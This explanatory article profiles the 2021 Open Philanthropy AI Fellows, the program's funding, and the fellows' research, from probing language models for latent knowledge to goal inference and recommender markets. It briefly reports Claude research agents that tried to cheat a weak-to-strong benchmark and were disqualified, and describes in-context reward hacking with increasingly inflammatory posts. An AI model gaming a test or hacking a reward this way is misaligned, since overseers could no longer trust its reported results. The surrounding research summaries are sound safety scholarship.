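# The 2021 Class of Open Philanthropy AI Fellows

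## What the fellowship paid for and who was chosen in 2021

The Open Phil AI Fellowship funded doctoral students in artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, ran the program and chose a new class of fellows every spring from 2018 to 2022. In April 2021 it named Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Meena Jagadeesan, Jesse Mu and Tan Zhi-Xuan. Their class was the fourth of five and the smallest.

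### Why a grantmaker paid for doctorates

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but for years it still worked mainly with Good Ventures. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as it moved to advising several large donors. By its own count, it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

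The organization's interest in AI students goes back to an argument Holden Karnofsky made in 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Karnofsky expected the results to be good on the whole, but saw a risk of catastrophe through misuse or accident, and thought too few mainstream AI researchers were working on it. The main doubt was whether anyone could do useful work so far ahead of the technology. Karnofsky argued that some of the technical problems could already be studied, and that having more technically trained researchers thinking about the risks could matter later, even if their early results did not.

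That second argument leads fairly directly to paying for doctorates. Dewey, the program officer then in charge of this area, called the strategy "field building" in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). The field was alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend or value. Dewey's simple example of a failure was a doctored picture of a panda. The people who train an image classifier want it to label pictures as a human would, but someone can alter a picture so that the classifier gives a label no human would. The worry was that systems that make important decisions could fail in the same sort of way.

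A research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where they can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. Before the fellowship, Open Philanthropy had supported students mostly through grants to their professors. Dewey wanted to pay students directly, arguing that they already had many of the necessary skills and that those who started early would have time to explore many approaches. In the talk, Dewey called the planned fellowship experimental and conceded that growing the field might not be the right strategy, though a funder could at least measure growth.

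### The terms of the award

Applications for the round that produced the 2021 class closed in October 2020. UCSB GradPost, a news site for graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published the terms. Each fellow would receive a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 in research support a year, and Open Philanthropy would also pay tuition and fees. Funding ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD. Full-time PhD students in any country could apply, whatever their research topic within AI.

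Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the same sums for the previous round, and Bergal's call for the following round, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), lists them too. Bergal also mentions travel and equipment as uses for the research money and says that support may be renewed after the initial period.

Payment normally stopped after the fifth year of a doctorate, so the award was worth more to students who won it earlier. Someone chosen just before starting would get $250,000 over five years, made up of $200,000 in stipend and $50,000 for research. Someone with four years left would get $200,000 in total. Open Philanthropy also paid tuition, which varied by university, so it could only estimate what a class would cost. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Tan co-wrote, still acknowledges the fellowship as Tan's funding more than three years after the award.

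The fellowship was a grant in the broad sense of money given for some purpose without expecting it back, but it did not pay for a particular piece of work, as a project grant does. Open Philanthropy also made project grants. In its newsletter for the same quarter, Open Philanthropy (2021) announced funding for MIT and the University of Tübingen to study robustness, roughly a system's ability to keep working under unfamiliar or hostile conditions, as a means of improving AI safety.

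Open Philanthropy gave fellows a "broad mandate" rather than a set topic. According to its record of the award, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), they were to work out which kinds of research would be most valuable and then act on their own judgment. The terms required no particular paper or other deliverable. Fellows remained students at their universities rather than becoming employees, and Open Philanthropy assigned them no work.

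The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has offered a narrower doctoral fellowship, with the same $40,000 stipend and $10,000 research fund but only for research on "AI existential safety", which concerns threats to humanity's survival.

### How Open Philanthropy chose

Open Philanthropy said it chose the fellows for their academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and desire to build their research around the large and lasting effects that AI could have on the world. These criteria describe the applicant rather than a project, so a student could work on nearly anything in AI, provided the selectors believed that the student cared where AI was heading.

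Earlier classes show how broad the fellowship's scope was. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) lists Noam Brown, who had built a program that beat top professionals at poker, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy chose Cody Coleman, whose research aimed to make machine learning cheaper. Neither topic is alignment in the narrow sense. The obvious weakness of this design is that a fellow could receive five years of support and never work on the risks that motivated the program. Open Philanthropy was betting on what fellows would later choose to do, and it gave up most of the control it would have had with a project grant.

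Open Philanthropy did keep some informal influence. Michael Janner, a 2018 fellow, thanks two early managers of the program in a doctoral thesis, *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), for "pushing me to think about the larger impacts of my work". The funder was hoping for this kind of effect, but the example is weak evidence about the program as a whole, because thesis acknowledgments tend to be generous and Janner is only one fellow, from a different class.

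Open Philanthropy also wanted the fellows to form a community with a culture of "trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence". In April 2021, it planned to hold gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could learn about each other's work and meet other researchers with similar interests. This plan doesn't show how often the class actually met. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) repeats the language about community but omits the sentence about gatherings.

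### The five fellows

At the time of the award the members of the class stood as follows:

- Collin Burns was about to start a PhD in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, with an interest in making AI systems more trustworthy.
- Meena Jagadeesan was in the first year of a PhD at Berkeley, working on the theory of machine learning systems that affect people's incentives.
- Jesse Mu was a PhD student in computer science at Stanford, using language to make models easier to interpret.
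- Jared Quincy Davis, also a PhD student in computer science at Stanford, worked on the computing problems that arise when models learn the behavior of complex systems.
- Tan Zhi-Xuan was a PhD student at MIT, studying how a machine could infer human goals and values.

Open Philanthropy did not give a year of study for Mu, Davis or Tan. It reported 397 applicants and chose five, or about 1.3%.

Students anywhere could apply, but all five fellows were at just three American universities. Every other class had at least one fellow in Canada or Europe. Some of the five also shared advisers with earlier fellows. Mu's adviser, Noah Goodman, was already advising Alex Tamkin, a 2020 fellow. Moritz Hardt, one of Jagadeesan's three advisers, was advising Frances Ding from the 2020 class as well as Lydia Liu and Smitha Milli, whose names appear in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019).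 These ties suited a program that wanted a community, since some fellows would meet without any organized gathering. They also suggest that the program drew repeatedly on a fairly small academic circle, though the classes were too small for this to be strong evidence.

### Four fellows or five

The two organizations behind the award published different figures for it. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) reports about $1,300,000 over five years for five researchers. Open Philanthropy's page reports about $1,000,000 for four researchers, but profiles all five.

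Open Philanthropy was already using the lower count by July 15, 2021, about three months after the award, when its newsletter referred to four researchers. Good Ventures' page gives no date other than the award's, but it most likely preserves an initial estimate that Open Philanthropy then revised.

Why it did so is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy warned that the total was an estimate that might change with tuition costs and exchange rates. Exchange rates can hardly have mattered, since all five students were at American universities. Revised tuition costs could have changed the total, but they would not have reduced the number of fellows from five to four. The two sites had previously differed on the amount alone. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) lists $1,135,000 for that year's seven fellows, while Open Philanthropy lists $1,245,000.

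A typo also seems unlikely, because the totals differ along with the number of fellows. Good Ventures' figures work out to $260,000 per fellow and Open Philanthropy's to $250,000, and the $300,000 gap between the totals is roughly what one fellow would cost. So it looks as if Open Philanthropy removed one person's support from the budget but kept that person in the class, naming five fellows and perhaps expecting to pay only four. This could happen if, say, a fellow had money from elsewhere. Bergal's call for the next round explicitly welcomed students who already had funding and were drawn to the program's mission and community. But neither funder has explained the 2021 discrepancy, and the figures don't show which fellow it would involve.

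### The class among the other four

The amounts below come from the grants database of Open Philanthropy, and the applicant numbers from its pages on the individual classes.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 5 named | 397 | $1,000,000 |
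| 2022 | 11 | not given | $1,840,000 |

Open Philanthropy named 41 fellows in total and set aside about $8.7 million. The 2021 class had the fewest fellows in both Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' records. It also cost the least by Open Philanthropy's figures, but Good Ventures' figure of $1,300,000 would put its cost slightly above that of the 2018 class.

The 2021 class was also the hardest to get into of the four classes with a known number of applicants. The acceptance rate was a little under 4% in 2018, about 4.5% in 2019, about 2.6% in 2020 and 1.3% in 2021. Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, then held steady in 2021 while the number of places halved. Open Philanthropy did not explain why it chose so few fellows that year.

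The average amount per fellow is a poor measure of how generous each award was. It ranged from about $167,000 in 2022 to about $291,000 in 2019, although the annual stipend and research money were the same in at least the last three rounds. Differences in tuition and in the number of years each student had left explain some of the variation. In 2022, another funder also shared the cost of supporting some fellows.

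The 2021 class was small. The next class, in April 2022, had eleven fellows and was the program's largest and last.

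## Collin Burns and Jesse Mu: what language models know and how to train them

Burns and Mu spent their fellowship years on language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce it. Burns worked on what to do when a model contains information that its trainers can't check. Mu's best-documented work from those years made models cheaper to run and better at reasoning. That work is further from alignment than Burns's.

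### Reading answers from inside a model

A model that learns to imitate human writing will pick up common misconceptions. If it learns to write what human raters approve of, it may produce errors that the raters can't detect. Either way, it could have better information internally than it gives in its answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to extract that information from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Burns was then at Berkeley, and the paper acknowledges the fellowship.

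Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), needs no correct answers for training. It relies on the fact that a clear-cut statement and its negation can't both be true, or both false. It works as follows:

1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the language model and record the activations at the end of each.
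3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the final word.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to give each version a probability of being true. The language model itself does not change.

Call these probabilities p(yes) and p(no). Training looks for the probe with the smallest total of two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

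consistency penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence penalty = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that always gave 0.5 would meet that condition, so the authors added a confidence penalty. Training minimizes the total penalty, which is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for that probe and 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for one that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". To get a single answer, the authors averaged p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which comes to 0.85 for the second probe.

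The penalties don't determine which side of 0.5 means "yes", since a probe could track falsehood instead of truth. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, though they also described how one could in principle avoid using the answers.

They tested six models on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, completing stories and answering questions about a passage. They left T0 out of the averages because its developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Ordinary prompting, which means asking the model directly, got 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made the model choose the two answers equally often. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained much information that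 CCS missed.

The four-point advantage was also uneven across models. T5 went from 58.8% with prompting to 71.5% with CCS, which accounts for more than half of the average gain, while RoBERTa did about two points worse with CCS.

In a more interesting test for alignment, Burns and his coauthors put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut the accuracy of prompting on one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. But most of the models were not misled, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The prefix may therefore have lowered accuracy just because it was unfamiliar text, not because it made the model say something it "knew" to be false. They did not test models that were actively lying.

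### The trouble with looking for truth

CCS assumes that few other features inside a model are as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that consistency alone does not single out truth. A probe can get a perfect score by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. It outputs p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both penalties are zero regardless of the correct answer.

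The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, and a simple probe may not be able to express every property. So Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also ran experiments in which they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly.

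In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. In another, the prompt only described Alice's general views, and almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the topic. These setups are artificial, and CCS did well on the same reviews without the distractions. But someone using CCS on questions that nobody can answer would have no easy way to know whether the data contained a similar distraction.

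I think this is the main problem with the method, and the authors' broader worry makes it worse. A capable model probably represents what various people believe as well as what is true, and a person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same problem.

They also questioned whether the consistency idea contributed much to CCS's performance. Burns and colleagues had themselves reached 70.1% with a simpler method, which takes the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations and finds the direction in which it varies most. This is nearly as good as CCS, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from pairing the answers.

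Later work has clarified when CCS fails but has not removed the basic limitation. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) traces unreliable results to datasets whose pairs differ in more than one relevant feature, and reformulates the search so that those features are easier to separate. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), CCS usually beat chance when the model had no preceding text, but usually did worse than chance on questions relevant to a long conversation. Even on generic factual questions, it was not consistently reliable. This is a serious problem for lie detection, since a probe that works at the start of a conversation may give reversed answers later.

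### Training a strong model with a weak one

By December 2023 Burns was at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, working on a related problem. People train today's assistants partly by judging their answers, but if a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, its human supervisors may be unable to tell whether the code is safe. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of this problem that could already be tested, with a small model in place of the human.

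They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, many of them incorrectly. They then finetuned, or further trained, a much larger model on those labels. The larger model could learn to copy the mistakes, but they hoped it already understood the task well enough for imperfect labels to bring out what it knew, so that it would outperform the small model.

The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

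PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct answers. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The strong model has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

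The team used models from the GPT-4 family whose original training differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in computing power. The results varied a lot by task:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain finetuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
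| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, without the preferences: about 10 to 20 points more |

The confidence method lets the student model give an answer that differs from the label when its confidence in that answer is high. Like CCS, the method relies on knowledge the model already has, but the weak labels also indicate which task the trainer intends.

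The poor result on chatbot replies probably matters most for alignment. Developers train their assistants with models of human preferences, called reward models, so this task is the closest to actual practice. Burns and colleagues concluded that current methods of training from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They presented their fixes as proofs of concept because none worked consistently on every task.

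They also gave two reasons why the experiment might be too easy. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans say, so they may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a smaller model. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, which is encouraging only if it carries over to human supervisors. Second, the strong models' original training data probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, whereas nobody will have written down examples of superhuman work.

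Theorists have since tried to explain when the approach should work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's errors based on the weak model's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. It also warns against training for too long on weak labels, a problem Burns and colleagues had seen in practice. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which weak labels bring out a feature the strong model already has, while the strong model keeps its other abilities. This supports the original intuition, but only under the mathematical model's assumptions.

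### The two ideas after 2023

Burns moved to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in December 2024. There he contributed to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), in which a model labels a whole dataset and is then finetuned on those labels, without a probe or a weak supervisor. A search procedure starts from a few random labels, often eight, and keeps adding and revising labels, looking for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It penalizes contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one math problem correct.

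The method did as well as training on correct labels on tests of truthfulness and grade-school math. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The researchers were suspicious of results this good, so they repeated the work with the labels removed from the files, and one of them replicated it with separate code.

They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding.

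The method still has the limitation that Farquhar and colleagues identified. Such methods can bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model, but they can't specify which concept the user wants. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model had no way to learn that definition.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used weak-to-strong training to test whether AI could do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine Claude agents tried to raise PGR when a small open model supervised a larger one. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.93, combined both of Burns's earlier ideas by using a CCS probe to decide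 which weak labels to trust.

The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time, which makes it easy to fit a method to one test. Results on new tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97 score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up made coding performance worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems produced no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also tried to cheat, for instance by ignoring the weak supervisor and running code to check whether it was correct. The researchers caught and disqualified those entries.

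### Mu on prompts and reasoning

In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) tried to make prompts more efficient. Companies often put the same long instructions in front of every user's message, and the model has to process them each time. The instructions also take up part of the limited amount of text the model can handle at once.

Mu and colleagues trained models to compress an instruction into one or more "gist tokens". A token is a word or piece of a word, and a gist token is an extra one that has no meaning before training. The training text contains an instruction, then the gist token, then the user's input. Normally a model can use all the earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The researchers changed the attention mask, the table that controls which earlier tokens each token can use, so that the model could use the gist token but not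 the instruction when processing the input and producing the answer. If the instruction is "Translate this to French" and the input is "The cat", the model can give the right answer only if the gist token encodes the request to translate. After training, one can store the gist token's activations and discard the instruction.

The change takes about ten lines of code and requires no more computation than ordinary instruction training. Mu and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL, with about 130,000 training examples. One gist token worked about as well as several. In the hardest test, with new instructions written by people, an AI judge preferred the compressed version's answers 45.8% of the time for LLaMA and 42.5% for FLAN-T5, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Human judges preferred them 52.3% of the time for LLaMA and 40.6% for FLAN-T5. Compression therefore did little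 or no harm to LLaMA's answers but some harm to FLAN-T5's.

Gist tokens compressed instructions by up to 26 times and reduced computation by 40% compared with processing the full instruction every time. But developers can already store the activations of an uncompressed instruction in models like LLaMA, and compared with that, gist tokens saved only 0.11% of the computation and about 1% of the time. Their main advantage is that they take up less storage. Each stored token takes about 1 megabyte in LLaMA-7B, so compressing a 26-token instruction into one token reduces its size from about 27 megabytes to 1, which matters for a company that stores many prompts.

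Compressing an instruction loses some detail. One model working from a compressed instruction had to choose from a list of news categories and answered "Culture" when the category was "Arts & Culture". Another repeated itself for hundreds of tokens. Mu and colleagues warned developers to check for such errors before using the method, and this caution seems right if the instruction contains safety rules.

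Mu was also third of four authors on an earlier paper about reasoning, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had a model write out its reasoning for many questions, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and finetuned the model on it. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. Then they repeated the process with the improved model. On a test of common sense, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger. The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer can get through.

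Mu later worked on AI safety with researchers at Anthropic. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) cites one such paper, with Mu as third author after Evan Hubinger and Carson Denison.

### Degrees, and a short government appointment

The fellowship paid for doctorates, but it is unclear whether either man finished one. Burns was due to start at Berkeley in 2021 and was working at OpenAI by the end of 2023, so he probably left without the degree. Mu had already started at Stanford when he won the award and was still there in April 2023, so he may have finished.

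In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Burns to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests the most advanced AI models. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Burns was out of the job almost immediately, and there are two accounts of how that happened.

Ian Duncan of The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had pushed Burns out after four days on the job. According to the trade publication MeriTalk's summary of the story, Burns had to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to his ties to the company.

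The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) instead reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

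Both accounts could describe the same week, since new employees often spend their first days on onboarding. They differ mainly on whether Burns ever really held the position. The Post also gives a reason, while the official neither confirms nor denies that Anthropic was the issue. The Anthropic explanation is plausible, but it rests on unnamed sources.

Fall also left quickly. He resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the director of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily. The center still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

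## Meena Jagadeesan, Tan Zhi-Xuan and Jared Quincy Davis: markets, human goals and computing

Burns and Mu worked on language models. Jagadeesan and Tan focused more on the people around AI systems, and Davis on the computing power those systems use.

### How far a platform can move its users

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a measure of how much a company can influence the people whose behavior it tries to predict. For example, a company that recommends videos tries to predict what people will watch, but influencing what they watch is sometimes an easier way to make its predictions come true. It could reward creators for making consistent videos, so that the audience for each one becomes more predictable.

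They compare what each user does now with what that user would do after a change to the platform's algorithm:

performative power = the largest value, over all possible changes f, of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over all n users. z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what u would do after change f, and dist is the distance between the two. E is an expected value, since people's reactions are partly random.

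Suppose three viewers watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political video a day, and the platform could make either of two changes to its rankings. The first would move the viewers to 13, 23 and 30 minutes, an average change of (3 + 3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2 minutes. The second would move them to 0, 35 and 25 minutes, an average change of (10 + 15 + 5) ÷ 3 = 10 minutes. If these are the only options, the platform's performative power is 10 minutes. Total viewing would still be 60 minutes after the second change, so someone who looked only at the company's overall figures would miss a large shift in what each person watches.

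To calculate market share, a regulator first has to decide which market the company is in, which is hard when a service is free to viewers, depends on creators and earns its money from advertisers. Performative power can be measured without deciding this. A company can also have a large market share and little performative power. Hardt and colleagues describe a model in which two companies offer perfect substitutes and users go to whichever treats them better. Each company could have half the market, yet neither has any performative power. A monopolist has the whole market, but its power is still limited by how much better its service is than whatever users could do instead. The two-company result is an extreme case, because real users don't switch so freely.

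Hardt and colleagues also proved that a company with little performative power gains little from steering its users and does almost as well by fitting its model to its existing data. But if many such companies colluded, they could together have the power of a monopoly.

Measuring performative power exactly would require knowing the effect of every possible change, but the effect of any single change gives a minimum. The paper suggests using existing studies of what happens when a platform swaps the first two items on a list. If the swap makes viewers 10 percentage points less likely to choose the item that used to be on top, performative power is at least 0.1 on a scale based on those probabilities. This assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another chooses, which is doubtful on a site where people share videos.

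According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the measure can help investigators judge in advance whether a platform could cause a particular change, or assess the effect of something it has already done. But a large effect isn't necessarily harmful. An investigator who cares about harm has to choose a distance that reflects it, and people will disagree about that choice.

### When creators specialize

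In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022) studied when personalized recommendations lead creators to make different kinds of content. Their main result is that this depends on how varied the users are and how much it costs to make content that pleases several kinds of user at once, but not on the number of creators.

In their model, a film might have one score for comedy and another for drama. The platform shows each user the film that best matches their tastes, and a creator's profit is the number of users won minus the production cost. If a film's scores are the coordinates of an arrow, its production cost is the arrow's length raised to a power β.

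In one example, one user cares only about comedy and another only about drama. A film that scores 1 on comedy and 0 on drama has length 1 and costs 1. A film that scores 1 on both has length √2, so it costs 2 when β is 2, the same as two separate films. When β is 4, it costs 4, twice as much as the separate films. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, for these two users, creators can settle on a single genre only if β is at most 2. Above that they specialize, but with any finite number of creators, they spread over infinitely many mixtures of comedy and drama instead of simply dividing into the two.

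Competition drives profit to zero when all creators make the same genre, but specialized creators can make a profit because they have fewer close rivals. The model assumes that the platform knows users' tastes perfectly and that those tastes never change, so it leaves out the kind of steering that performative power measures.

Jagadeesan's later work includes a 2023 paper, listed on her website, on how better predictions can leave users worse off when providers compete for them. Her later paper closest to AI safety is *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), written with Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt. Reward hacking means doing well on a stated goal in a way that its designers didn't want. For instance, a model used to make posts popular might be given data on how its earlier posts did and write increasingly inflammatory ones, without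 any further training.

Jagadeesan held the fellowship until 2025. She is now an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the university's Computer and Information Science faculty list.

### Working out what someone wants

An AI system meant to help someone first has to know what that person is trying to do. People often don't say, or explain it badly. Tan's early work at MIT was on inferring people's goals from their actions. This method is called inverse planning because ordinary planning starts with a goal and works out the actions that achieve it.

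The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(actions)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. Estimating the second requires a model of how people choose. The most common one, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × its expected value), where β is unrelated to the β in Jagadeesan's model. When β is zero, people choose at random, so their actions reveal nothing about their goals. As β grows, they come closer to always making the best choice.

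Imagine someone on a street with a café to the left and a library to the right, each equally likely to be the destination. A step the wrong way makes the trip two steps longer. If the value of a choice is minus the length of the trip and β is 1, a person going to the café steps left with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or about 88%. A person going to the library steps left, by mistake, 12% of the time. After one step left:

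P(café | left) = (0.88 × 0.5) ÷ (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

A second step left raises the probability of the café to 98%, while a step back to the right instead would return it to 50%. The result also depends on the observer's starting assumptions. If the observer had thought the library three times as likely as the café, the first step left would raise the café's probability only to 71%. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives nearby goals a higher probability from the start.

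This allows for random slips, but people also fail because they don't think far enough ahead. In Tan's *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), the simulated person plans a little, acts, and then plans again. The algorithm keeps several guesses about the person's goal and plan, and extends each plan only when the person takes a new action. It can therefore infer the goal of someone who turns back or makes a mistake that can't be undone. For example, a person who uses their only key on the wrong door may still have wanted what was behind the other one.

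The observer also needs some idea of which goals are possible. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a way to generate candidate goals while watching someone act. When someone spelling words with lettered blocks puts an "i" on top of an "n", the system proposes "pink" as a goal and then tests it by inverse planning.

Inferring goals this way still requires an assumption about how people's actions relate to their goals. If the person on the street tended to walk away from what they wanted, a step left would be evidence that they wanted to go to the library. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favoring simple explanations is not enough to rule out explanations in which people act against their goals.

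### The case against preferences

Tan wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* with Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton. It takes on an assumption behind much alignment research, including a lot of work on inferring goals: that an AI system is aligned if it satisfies people's preferences. The paper calls this approach "preferentist" and divides it into four claims:

- People act, at least roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a numerical utility function can represent those preferences.
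- A rational agent maximizes expected utility, and AI systems should do so too.
- An AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

The authors dispute the first claim by arguing that people's values sometimes can't be compared on a single scale. Someone might be unable to choose between a well-paid job and one close to a sick parent. If the two jobs had equal utility, a slightly higher salary for one should decide the choice, but often it doesn't. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

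The authors also argue that preferences come from reasons and values. If someone takes the train instead of a plane, an assistant can't infer from that choice alone whether the reason was price, fear of flying or concern about the climate. It needs to know the reason to predict what the person would want if the train were more expensive.

They also reject the second claim, arguing that an agent can be rational without preferences that fit together into one utility function. For a system meant as a tool, consistency within a narrow task may be enough. Expected utility theory also doesn't distinguish good preferences from bad ones, so a person who consistently wanted to hurt others would satisfy it.

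The third and fourth claims are the most relevant to how developers train AI systems. A person's preferences change over time and differ between contexts, so it is unclear which ones a general assistant should satisfy. Adding up many people's preferences is also a problem because the answers developers collect may not be preferences at all. A rater who decides which of two replies is more helpful is applying a standard of helpfulness, and might personally enjoy the other reply more. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts this point and describes training on human feedback as alignment with the standards of a particular context.

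Tan and the other authors propose making those standards the explicit target. Each AI system would follow norms suited to its social role, and the people with a stake in it would negotiate those norms. A tutoring system would have a reason not to write a student's essay, even if the student wanted it to. Different systems would have different standards, instead of one system trying to satisfy all of humanity.

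The criticism is more convincing than the alternative. A defender of preferences could answer some of it by counting only informed and considered preferences, but would then be admitting that something besides preference decides which ones count. Defenders of the alternative have to explain who gets to negotiate and what happens when the negotiators can't agree. The authors describe their arguments as relatively brief and do not present them as decisive.

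Later papers have mostly built on the critique, but they also show problems with replacing preferences with negotiated standards. *Position* (2026) agrees that matching preferences is the wrong goal and argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws. But if people's preferences can be harmful, people may bring the same flaws to a negotiation over standards. *Positive Alignment* (2026) would sometimes let the standards of a role override what a person prefers, which could easily become paternalism. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* criticizes current training for using a snapshot of preferences that doesn't update after deployment. Negotiated standards would also go out of date unless people kept renegotiating them.

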